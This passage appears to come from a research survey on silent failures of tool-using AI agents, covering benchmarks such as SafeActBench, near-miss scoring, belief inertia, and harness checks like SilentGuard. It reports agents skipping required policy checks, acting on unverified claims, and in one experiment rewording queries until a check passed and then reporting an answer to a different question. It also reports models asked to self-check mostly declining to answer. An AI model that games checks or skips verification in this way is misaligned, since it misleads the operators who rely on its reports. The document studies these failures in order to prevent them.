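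Collecting evidence may explain only part of that difference. In another comparison, the agents received the proposed action whether or not they were also given the evidence, and were scored only on whether they correctly chose to allow, block or defer it. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 100% with the evidence supplied and 94.9% when it had to find the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scored 99.0% and 93.9%. The gap may be smaller here because the agents didn't have to construct the action, or because the score didn't require every lookup on the list.

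### Stopping too early and acting too early

Lin and colleagues used the logs to find where the failures began. The table shows each model in its developer's own harness.

| Model | Stopped before finishing the investigation | Acted before finishing the investigation | Succeeded after finishing the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.9% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
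| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.4% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21.7% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.9% | 66.9% | 97.7% |

The first column covers cases where the agent should have taken no action. An agent that stopped early in these cases did no damage, but it had not established a reason to stop. The other two columns cover runs of the single-action cases in which the agent acted. An early action counts as a failure even if the state permitted it, so these figures are not rates of harmful actions.

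Agents that finished the investigation rarely failed afterward, except for DeepSeek in the shared harness, which succeeded 83.3% of the time. This suggests that most failures on single-action cases begin with incomplete evidence. It doesn't prove that more lookups would make the other runs succeed as often, because agents may have finished the investigation more often in easier cases.

In the chained, multi-step tasks, between 12% and 80% of runs, depending on the configuration, reached an action with a required fact still missing. Between 12% and 33% carried out at least one action but failed to complete the workflow correctly, which can leave a company with a half-finished job.

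Measuring only early actions can overstate an agent's improvement, because the agent may instead fail to act at all. GLM acted too early in 66% of the single-action cases in ZCode and 29% in the shared harness, but the share in which it never acted rose from 1% to 37%, so its overall failure rate barely changed.

### Correct outcomes behind skipped checks

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents reach the right final state after skipping a check that company policy requires. In one example, an airline allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer says, "I booked this morning," and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. The outcome is right if the customer is telling the truth, but a customer who booked last month could get a refund by saying the same thing.

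Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model converts the written policy into guard code, such as a function that looks up the booking date and checks that fewer than 24 hours have passed.
2. After a run, a program finds each call that changed something and runs the guard code for that call.
3. When the guard code needs to look something up, the program searches the earlier part of the log for that lookup or another one that returned the same information.
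4. If it finds neither and the final state is correct, the run counts as a near miss.

The researchers ran six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 airline tasks, four times each. Depending on the model, near misses made up 8.4% to 17.3% of the runs in which the agent changed something. GPT-5 had the highest rate, with 17 near misses in 98 such runs.

These percentages are based on a total that includes runs that ended in the wrong state, which couldn't count as near misses. They therefore understate how often a correct change lacked a check, and they don't show which model checks most carefully. Qwen2.5 72B had the lowest rate, 8.4%, but of its 200 runs, it changed something in 144 and reached the right state in only about 78. Its 12 or so near misses were therefore at least 15% of its successful runs that involved a change.

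Agents most often failed to check a flight's status before moving a customer to it, although policy allows the move only if the flight is marked "available." They also sent refunds or new charges to the payment method on the original booking without checking that it was still in the customer's account.

The result depends on the quality of the guard code and the log search. One of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand. Claude Sonnet 4's search code matched those labels exactly, but about 60% of the near misses flagged by GPT-5.1-Codex's code were false alarms, because the code missed lookups the agent had made. A company that adopted the method would need to check the generated code before trusting its counts. The six models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may skip fewer checks.

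### Changes made after a lookup fails

In the near misses, the agent could have made the lookup. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* introduces APIFault, which makes a necessary lookup fail and tracks what the agent changes afterwards. The task, tools, simulated user and scoring stay the same. APIFault measures whether each later change had support, whereas earlier fault tests mostly measured whether agents noticed an error. Only successful tool responses and details that the rules allow the user to supply count as support.

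On airline tasks, agents that tried to work around the failed lookup could complete the task while making changes they had no grounds for. Agents that stopped, passed the case to a person or had to verify the facts again made fewer unsupported changes. They also finished less work on their own, so the extra safety would require more staff time or cause delays for a company.

In a similar experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases and counted how often three agents acted anyway. Without the record, the agents acted in about half the cases, 37 to 45 percentage points less often than when they could get it. The researchers then kept the record unavailable and changed what else the agents saw.

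| What the agent received | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| A warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| The relevant tool responses, gathered together | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| A claim by the requester that the missing record had been checked and was fine | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

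The warning had no clear effect, like several of the general warnings in earlier experiments. Surprisingly, the requester's assurance reduced actions the most. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between the assurance and what the agent could see. The assurance may also have made the agent notice a gap it would otherwise have overlooked. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. It would also be risky to conclude that agents generally distrust unsupported assurances, since the agents in Rabinovich and colleagues' study accepted a customer's word often enough to produce near misses.

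In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the agent had made some effort to investigate by calling the tool that should have returned the record. It is unclear from the logs whether these agents requested that exact record or recognized that it was missing.

### Information that was missing, unsought or unused

An unsupported action can have three different causes, and a log is usually enough to identify the first two.

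| Where the deciding fact was | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| No tool could return it | The hidden last event in *Global Coherence* | A new source of information, or permission to decline |
| A tool could return it, but the agent never looked | The charge C2 | A required lookup before the action |
| It was in the context, but the agent didn't act on it | A visible object that the agent keeps searching for | A clearer statement of the fact, or better training |

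*AgentPerturb* (2026) gives another example of an agent failing to look for a fact it needed. The agent had to calculate how much value a company would gain from an acquisition, which required the buyer's trading multiple of 17.1. The researchers deleted the multiple from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could search. The agent searched the deck only for the figure its notes mentioned. It didn't look for the multiple or ask the user for it.

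An agent may also recognize that a fact is missing and continue anyway. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) tested agents on a series of sums in which each step needed earlier answers, some of which were no longer in the context. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 stated that it no longer had the answer it needed and then carried on. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the answers it still had and submitted 3090, when the correct sum was 6392. Both Claude models had enough information to know that they shouldn't answer. A GPT-5.6 model also submitted 3090, but didn't mention a gap.

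It is harder to show from a log that an agent had a fact but didn't use it, so two studies tried to infer the model's belief separately from its action.

### The belief-action gap in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-20b on a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. The agent had to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. It saw the whole map before every move, so it had every fact about the state.

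The researchers inferred the model's beliefs in two ways. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the agent's position and the status of the key and door from the model's internal activity. They also asked the model direct questions about the map, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall.

They then estimated how much the agent valued each state, based on its past choices. Let $q$ be the belief inferred by the probes, $g$ the estimated value of a state, and $T(s,a)$ the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The belief-action gap is

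$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

The first quantity is zero if the agent picked the best action given its belief, and larger if it ignored a better one. The second measures how much the agent would gain by knowing the state exactly, like the $19.80 value of a perfect check in the snapshot example. The two add up to the agent's total expected loss.

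| Average over 3,194 moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from not acting on the belief | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its inferred beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. If the estimates are right, the agent improved by making better use of what it knew rather than by learning more about the map.

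The estimates are rough, however. After the agent had reasoned, the probes identified its exact position in unfamiliar states only 13.1% of the time, and the value estimates predicted only 45.2% of its moves, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in the estimates rather than in the agent. The uncertainty in the table also comes from using probes to read the model, since the map was complete.

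When asked directly, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked in three moves where the agent walked into a wall. But these are only three examples, and the researchers asked the questions in a separate run of the model. A question about a wall can direct the model's attention to it, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model was using that fact when it moved.

Another experiment shows why finding a belief in a model's internal activity is weak evidence that the belief causes its actions. The researchers could predict from this activity how decided the model was about its next move. But when they edited the activity to push the model toward a particular move, it switched to that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random edit. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that recommended its second choice changed its preferred move in at least 62.5% of cases,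 depending on how confident it had been.

### Belief inertia in simulated households

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents that ignore what they have just seen. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent reads that there is a knife on the table and then keeps looking for one. The researchers collected 100 such cases from small models they had trained for these tasks.

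To infer a belief, they added a yes-or-no question to the conversation, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. They then subtracted the difference the model showed when it received the question alone. For a history $h$ and a question $q$, with $\ell$ as the model's score for a word, the inferred belief is

$$\beta(h,q) = \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h,q)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\emptyset,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\emptyset,q)\big].$$

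A positive value means the history has moved the model toward "yes." In a check on 100 samples, the inferred belief agreed with the agent's next written thought 96% of the time when that thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes."

The researchers measured this belief at three points. Before the action, it was weak in either direction. After the action but before its result arrived, it was strong and wrong. The result moved it slightly toward the truth, but not enough to reverse it. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. The problem persisted in 95% of the cases when the history was shortened to the last two exchanges, so a crowded context doesn't explain it.

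When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the conversation, the inferred beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often. This suggests the wrong beliefs contributed to the failures. But the description covered the true state, so it may have included useful facts besides the one the agent had ignored.

Wang and colleagues also had agents predict the result of each action, compare the prediction with what happened, and write down an updated belief. This helped small trained models the most. One with 3 billion parameters went from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar science tasks. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2, which was already prompted to reason before each step, gained between 0.7 and 3.1 percentage points.

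Both studies used small models in simple worlds with fixed rules, and Wang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent had already ignored an observation. They show that an agent can fail even when it has the right fact, but not how often current models do so when handling refunds. In SafeActBench, which is closer to that kind of work, agents by contrast nearly always succeeded when they had all the evidence for a single action. The simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* was much harder, and agents there often failed even with the right documents. The share of failures caused by missing information therefore seems to depend on how hard the facts are to apply.

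### Whether a list of required evidence is fair

A list of required evidence may reflect one person's idea of how to do the job. An agent could fail the test even if it established the same facts in another way, or knew enough without one of the listed lookups.

Some of SafeActBench's failures support this objection. In one case, Claude completed the investigation of a refund request that lacked proof of cancellation and correctly issued no refund, but it failed because it labeled its decision "block" when the answer key had "defer." In another, Claude filed a compliance report, archived the receipt and created a deadline task, but it couldn't close the workflow because it had not consulted one specific legal rule. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) separates such failures from wrong outcomes by reporting two scores, one for reaching the correct state and one that also requires the prescribed reads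 and output format.

Near-miss counts depend on similar choices. The airline benchmark originally had no tool for looking up a flight's status, so Rabinovich and colleagues added one, and agents skipped that check more than any other. The program also accepted other lookups that returned the same information, such as a search for available flights.

Lin and colleagues tested whether their scoring program also accepts evidence obtained in other ways. It accepted all 175 runs in which the evidence came from a different lookup, a different tool or several observations combined, and rejected all 50 in which the evidence was out of date or about the wrong thing. An earlier version had rejected four valid runs because of a date-handling error, which the researchers fixed before the main test. Human reviewers also judged whether the evidence supported each of 300 agent actions, and disagreed with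 the program on only five.

This is good evidence that the ledger works, although the reviewers were members of the research team. It is weaker evidence for the overall scores and the rates of early action, because those depend on whether the agent completed the required investigation, which sometimes includes consulting a prescribed source. Some actions counted as early may have had enough support from other sources.

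Scoring only the final state has the same problem, because someone still has to write the correct final state. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the benchmark's 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Rabinovich and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark's successor.

Sometimes a rule requires the procedure itself. If a bank must be able to show an auditor that it verified a customer's identity, an agent that skips the check has broken the rule even if the customer is who they claim to be. Evaluators can fairly score the agent on the check as long as its instructions or the policies it can read include the requirement.

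In other cases, a tester can find out whether a lookup matters without requiring the agent to make it. The tester changes the fact the lookup would return so that the action becomes invalid, then runs the agent again. An agent that reached the right answer by another route should now stop, while one that was merely lucky will act as before. Lin and colleagues did this in up to 22 cases by changing one field in a record. In the shared harness, DeepSeek and GLM still acted in about a quarter of them. They can't have reached the right answer by another route in those cases, because the changed field had made the action wrong.

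## Tool designs and automatic checks that preserve what matters

A well-designed tool response can mark its own gaps for the agent. This can't prevent every silent failure, so the harness may also have to test answers and decide what to do with bad ones.

### A response that shows its own gaps

Suppose the agent cleaning up snapshots asks for production snapshots whose source volume no longer exists. A poor response might look like this, with one entry shown:

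```json
{
  "snapshots": [
    {"id": "snap-0b1c", "size_gb": 200, "images": [], "restored_by": []}
  ]
}
```

A better response to the same query has a few more fields:

```json
{
  "account": "production (111122223333)",
  "read_at": "2026-12-05T09:14:07Z",
  "filters_applied": {"source_volume": "missing"},
  "returned": 100,
  "total": 640,
  "next_page": "p2",
  "snapshots": [
    {"id": "snap-0b1c",
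     "size_gb": 200,
     "images": {"status": "none"},
     "restored_by": {"status": "unknown"}}
  ]
}
```

The two empty lists in the poor response look alike but have different causes. The wrapper searched for machine images and found none. It had no way to find out who restores the snapshot, but it filled that field with an empty list anyway. An agent could easily read the second list as "nobody uses this." The better response separates "none" from "unknown." It also shows that 540 matching snapshots are still to come, that the data describe production, and when the tool read them.

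The developer has to fill in `filters_applied` from the query the service ran. If the wrapper copies the agent's request into that field, the response will list a filter even when the service ignored it.

These fields don't reveal the outside auditor, but they give the agent a reason to ask someone before deleting the snapshot.

### What the Model Context Protocol can express

The Model Context Protocol has few standard fields for this kind of information, but developers can define their own. The current revision dates from July 28, 2026. Its maintainers were still organizing the next one in November (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

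| Information | Standard field in a tool result | What a developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a list is complete | None (`nextCursor` covers listings such as the list of available tools) | A total and a next-page token |
| When the tool read the data | None (`lastModified` gives the time a resource last changed) | A time of reading |
| Which resource the data describe | An address, if the tool returns a resource or a link to one | The account, environment and ID |
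| Which filters the service applied | None | A list of applied filters |
| "Unknown" as distinct from "none" | None (the protocol permits `null` and empty lists but doesn't define what they mean) | A status with fixed values |

The Model Context Protocol also defines a field, `ttlMs`, that specifies how many milliseconds a program may treat a result as fresh. The field applies to listings and to reads of stored resources, so ordinary tool results don't have it.

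A developer can declare the extra fields as required in a tool's output schema. The server must then return results that match the schema, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that the receiving program check them. This check would catch a missing total but not a wrong one. If the input schema sets `additionalProperties: false`, a misspelled filter name produces an error that the agent can correct, instead of a search without the filter.

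### Fields that never reach the model

A tool result has one place for text and images, `content`, and another for data in named fields, `structuredContent`. The protocol doesn't specify which one the harness should pass to the model. In June 2026, *Structured Content vs Content* examined the source code of 19 open-source programs that receive tool results.

| What the program passes to the model | Programs |
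|---|---|
| Only `content` | 10 |
| `structuredContent` if present, without the text | 4 |
| Both | 4 |
| Both, with `structuredContent` alone if `content` is empty | 1 |

A developer who puts "640 matches, 100 returned" only in `structuredContent` would lose it in ten of these programs, and one who puts it only in the text would lose it in four. *Structured Content vs Content* found that 18 of 22 popular servers send only text. Another server's developers wrote output schemas for its database tools, but a shared library removed them before they reached any client.

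The loss can be hard to spot because the user may see data that the model never receives. Beno (2026), in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, sent the coding program Cursor results with an empty `content` field and the data in `structuredContent`. Cursor showed the data to the user but gave the model an empty result with no error. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed the problem and suggested also returning the data as text. Beno also tested Claude Code and the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps, which prefer `structuredContent` when both fields are present.

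The safest design for now is to put the key facts in both the text and the structured data that a tool returns. Datalayer's *Results* describes a change of this kind in tools for Jupyter, a program for running code in notebooks. One tool used to return a table as plain text, and when its columns moved, agents read the wrong column and got no error message. The tools now return both formats. If a program passes both to the model, the model receives everything twice, so a developer might duplicate only a short summary of completeness, source and time rather than hundreds of rows.

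### How SilentGuard tests a count

Better fields help only if the service fills them in correctly. SilentGuard checks a service's numbers by sending it more queries. Dip and colleagues published SilentGuard in November 2026 along with their survey of 15 research services.

Suppose a catalog has 120 human samples, 30 of them from the liver. When the agent asks for the number of human liver samples, the harness then requests the total number of human samples and the number that are not from the liver. The liver and non-liver counts should add up to the total.

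| Query | Service works | Service ignores the liver filter |
|---|---|---|
| Human and liver | 30 | 120 |
| Human and not liver | 90 | 120 |
| Sum of the two | 120 | 240 |
| Human | 120 | 120 |
| Result of the check | Passes | Fails |

In general, let $N(F)$ be the count for a set of conditions $F$. If $F_{-i}$ is the same set without condition $C_i$, a service that filters correctly must satisfy

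$$N(F) + N(F_{-i} \wedge \neg C_i) = N(F_{-i}).$$

The harness tests this for every condition, so a request with two conditions needs four extra queries and one with three needs six. The agent's model takes no part in these queries. SilentGuard as a whole works as follows:

1. If the service publishes a list of parameters, the harness rejects any request that uses another one and gives the agent the permitted names.
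2. After a call, the harness tests the result. For a count, it uses the sums above. For a list, it checks that every record meets the filter, that none appears twice and that the number of records matches the reported total.
3. If a test fails, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new result only if it passes.
4. If the repeat fails too, the harness withholds the value or adds a warning, depending on how reliable the failed test is.
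5. The harness accepts a final count only if it passed the test. It also requires that count to come from a query with at least as many conditions as any other in the run, so the agent can't answer with the total for all human samples. After rejecting two answers, it replies that the count cannot be determined.

Step 4 depends on the difference between exact and learned checks. Every correctly working service must pass an exact check, such as the sum. A learned check is a pattern from earlier responses, such as "prices are always positive," and a correct response may break it. Dip and colleagues set the false-alarm rate to zero for an exact check and estimate it as $1/(n+2)$ for a learned check that held in $n$ clean examples.

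| Result of the checks after the repeat | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| All pass | Releases the result |
| A failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1% | Withholds the value |
| Every failed check has a higher rate | Releases the result with a warning |

A learned check would need 98 clean examples to justify withholding a value, but none in the study had more than 52. The harness therefore withheld a value when an exact check failed and only gave a warning when a learned check failed.

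### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested the method on a catalog of 400 invented records. Agents had to count the records that met two or three conditions, and the service returned only a number, so they couldn't inspect the records. The researchers introduced six kinds of fault, such as dropping a filter or treating "and" as "or." Each fault affected every call, and the service always reported success. The table gives averages for seven open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick.

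| Arrangement | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Prompt with a checklist for inspecting results | 72.3% | 84.1% |
| Prompt that urges caution and permits "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Second model judges the result without the extra counts, and the harness blocks what it rejects | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Warning when the count check fails | 70.1% | 86.3% |
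| The same warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Second model sees the extra counts, and the harness blocks what it rejects | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Blocking and permission to abstain had almost no effect without the extra counts. A wrong count of 120 looks as ordinary as a correct count of 30, so neither the agent nor a second model had any sign that it was wrong.

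Agents that had the evidence often noticed the problem and answered anyway. After a warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the second model flagged a count as suspect but the harness didn't block the count, agents reported it in 77.4% of runs.

The tasks may have encouraged this behavior, because their answer format was `count=<n>` and the warning alone didn't offer an alternative. SilentGuard's message allows the agent to answer that the count cannot be determined. It is therefore fairer to compare 18.2% with 1.7%, since the agent was allowed to abstain in both cases. The retrieval-status prompt described earlier similarly worked because it gave the model an acceptable way to report a failure.

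The warning's effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across the seven models with permission to abstain, but was below 4% for all of them with SilentGuard.

Removing the failed count from the agent's view also helped. In a version that accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong overall, and 24.8% were wrong for the worst model. In about half of those errors, the agent kept changing its query until it passed the check, then reported a count that answered a different question.

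These results deserve more trust than most tests that inventors run on their own new methods, because Dip and colleagues wrote down 39 predictions before running the planned experiments and reported the 13 that failed. But they chose faults that break the sum, so the 1.7% error rate applies only to problems the method can detect.

### Results with GPT-5.6

The researchers later ran the same tasks on three OpenAI models.

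| Arrangement | GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong | GPT-5.6 Terra, wrong | GPT-5.6 Luna, wrong | Average correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% | 71.8% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| The model runs the count check itself | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 20.4% |
| SilentGuard | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 98.1% |

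Without a guard, Sol had the best score when there was no fault and the worst when there was one. A more capable model is better at forming the query and reporting the count, which doesn't help if the count is wrong. But Sol made the best use of a warning. For a company that uses only Sol, a warning with permission to abstain prevents nearly as many wrong answers as SilentGuard does, although it also prevents some correct answers when there is no fault.

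Asking the models to run the check themselves nearly eliminated wrong answers but made the agents almost useless on working services. The researchers think the models mostly refused to answer, but they published only answer counts for these runs, which don't show why usefulness fell.

### What the checks cost

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by answering "cannot be determined". When there was a fault, it gave that answer 95.8% of the time and a correct answer 2.4% of the time, compared with 16.4% correct without a guard. Some faults don't change the count, and SilentGuard withholds those correct numbers along with the wrong ones.

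If a quarter of an agent's counting tasks run into a fault, then at the measured rates an agent without SilentGuard would answer about 90 of every 100 tasks, 68 correctly and 22 wrongly. With SilentGuard, it would answer about 67 tasks, 65 correctly and 2 wrongly. Avoiding 20 wrong answers is worth losing three correct ones when the agent is about to delete something.

The extra queries roughly doubled the time per task when there was a fault, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and nearly tripled the tokens the agent processed. Checking the conditions one at a time and stopping at the first failure caught just as many faults, with an average of 2.3 extra queries on faulty results instead of 5.2. Either version could still cost too much if a service charges per query, or exceed the limit if it caps the number of queries.

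Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness repair the answer by recounting in another way. This worked well on the original faults, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. But on six new kinds of fault, 102 of 216 answers were wrong, and the harness had marked 49 of these as verified, so a user would have no reason to doubt them.

### Faults that pass the check

SilentGuard did much worse on the new faults than on the original ones. In a test of the harness without a model, it reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. It never released a wrong count when the check failed, so all the remaining errors came from faults that left the sum intact.

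Suppose we change the liver example so that ten of the 120 human samples have the tissue label "liver tumor," and the service matches "liver" to any label starting with that word. A search for "liver" then returns 40 samples instead of 30, and a search for "not liver" returns 80. The total is still 120, so the check passes. A test that relies only on the service's own results can't detect that a search term matches the wrong labels if the service applies the same matching rule every time.

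The check can also reject a correct count. If the service counts liver samples correctly but ignores the word "not," it returns 30 for both queries, and 30 + 30 is not 120. If ten human samples have no recorded tissue, a service may leave them out of both groups and return 30 and 80, which add up to only 110. The check can also fail when live data changes between queries. The sum held in all 25 queries the researchers tried on real services, but that is a small test.

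Missing records are the hardest case. When the task was to list records rather than count them, SilentGuard cut wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5% on new faults, but correct lists also fell from 56.7% to 7.1%. The harness can detect a record that doesn't belong in a list, but it can detect a missing one only when a total or another query exposes the gap.

### Rejecting a bad request before it runs

On real services, SilentGuard's simplest check, which rejects parameters that aren't on the published list, reduced wrong answers about as much as the full system. Agents answered counting questions on nine public research services, using documentation in which the researchers had changed one filter name. Without a guard, 89.8% of answers were wrong. With SilentGuard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% were correct. With the parameter check alone, 21.0% were wrong.

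This is also the only test in which the agents usually recovered, probably because the rejection listed the valid names. A service's developer could protect every user in the same way by returning that error. Most of the remaining errors were on services such as NCBI, where the filter goes inside the search text, so a list of parameters doesn't help.

The parameter check didn't help when the parameter name was right but its value was wrong. In another test, the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, which ignores dates it can't read. With the parameter check alone, every answer was wrong. The full SilentGuard also changed the date and checked whether the count changed, which reduced wrong answers to 20.0%. Only 2.9% of answers were correct, and most of the rest were "cannot be determined."

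### Outcome Monitors

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, August 2026) describes software that learns patterns from successful runs of other tasks, for example that a price is positive or that the order number in a response matches the one in the request. If a result breaks a pattern, the software leaves the result in place and adds a note that names the broken pattern and lists other tools that could do the same step. The agent then decides what to do.

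| Study and test | Without Outcome Monitors | With Outcome Monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Panthi and Abdelfattah, difficult workflows from the ToolMaze benchmark | 10.9% completed | 28.1% completed |
| Panthi and Abdelfattah, τ-bench retail tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% completed | 55% completed |
| Dip and colleagues, ToolMaze with silent faults | 23.2% completed with a checklist prompt | 30.5% completed |
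| Dip and colleagues, counting tasks | 74.0% wrong | 72.2% wrong |

A second DeepSeek model improved by 12 points on the retail tasks. Dip and colleagues' replication on ToolMaze also suggests that the notes help, though its completion rates aren't directly comparable with the original ones because it used different models and workflows. On the counting tasks, the notes almost never appeared when needed. A wrong count is still a positive whole number, so the learned patterns flagged only 3.5% of runs with a fault, compared with 6.2% of runs without one. Blocking the flagged results still left 70.9% of answers wrong, so the weakness on these tasks was poor detection, not the choice to advise rather than block.

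The notes seem to work mainly by pointing to another tool. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of alternatives, the improvement disappeared, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Adding more detail about the broken pattern had no measurable effect. This suggests a limit on what withholding bad values can achieve, since an agent that learns only that a value is bad may have to stop when a working alternative would let it finish the task.

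Detection also fell to about 46% on faults modeled on real incidents. The software caught 25 of 30 problems with structured values but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. Agents completed no more tasks than before. Across 114 pairs of runs without a fault, false-alarm notes coincided with five extra completions and five extra failures.

SilentGuard had no exact checks for ToolMaze, so it used learned ones and could only warn. Agents completed 36.0% of the tasks with silent faults when using SilentGuard, compared with 32.7% when using a checklist combined with Outcome Monitors. The advantage came from repeating suspicious calls when the fault affected only the first call. Agents completed 43.7% when every call was sent twice, but this repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run.

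### Better models or checks outside the model

The best argument for relying on models is that somebody has to write every automatic check. Dip and colleagues reviewed 84 operations in 13 well-documented public services and found that 61 allowed an exact check. Those 61 included none of the five operations that wrote data, and free text rarely has a property that code can test. A capable model can read a policy, notice that an appendix seems to be missing and ask for it, even if nobody anticipated the gap. Sol's results also show that some models already act on a clear warning.

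However, a model with better judgment still needs to receive the evidence. Dip and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-4-mini, to refuse suspect counts. It learned to refuse them for most kinds of fault it hadn't seen in training, but only when the harness showed it the result of the count check. A company that relies on a model's response to warnings also has to test again whenever it changes models, since Sol gave 2.3% wrong answers and Luna gave 45.1% with the same warning and permission.

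A harness can withhold a bad value before the agent uses it. If the mistake is found later, other work may already depend on it. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends meeting invitations based on an outdated calendar; repeating the calendar search doesn't withdraw the invitations.

| Failure | What a better model or prompt can do | What a check outside the model can do |
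|---|---|---|
| The tool returns an unreadable value | Recognize it and report the failure | Block it if the schema defines valid values |
| The service ignores a filter | Find out by sending more queries | Reject the parameter or test the sum |
| A list stops after the first page | Fetch the rest if the response shows there is more | Fetch the rest or withhold claims about the whole list |
| A record changes after the agent reads it | Reread it, which leaves a gap before the write | Close the gap with a commit guard |
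| The agent has the facts but misapplies a rule | Apply the rule correctly | Refuse the action if code can express the rule |
| The service gives consistent but false answers | Compare them with another source | Compare them with another source |
| Nobody recorded that an auditor needs the snapshot | Ask before deleting | Require approval for every such deletion |

A harness should therefore withhold a value when an exact check proves that something is wrong, and leave the decision to the model when the evidence is weaker. In the last row, the model and the harness can only pass the decision to a person, which helps only if that person knows about the auditor.
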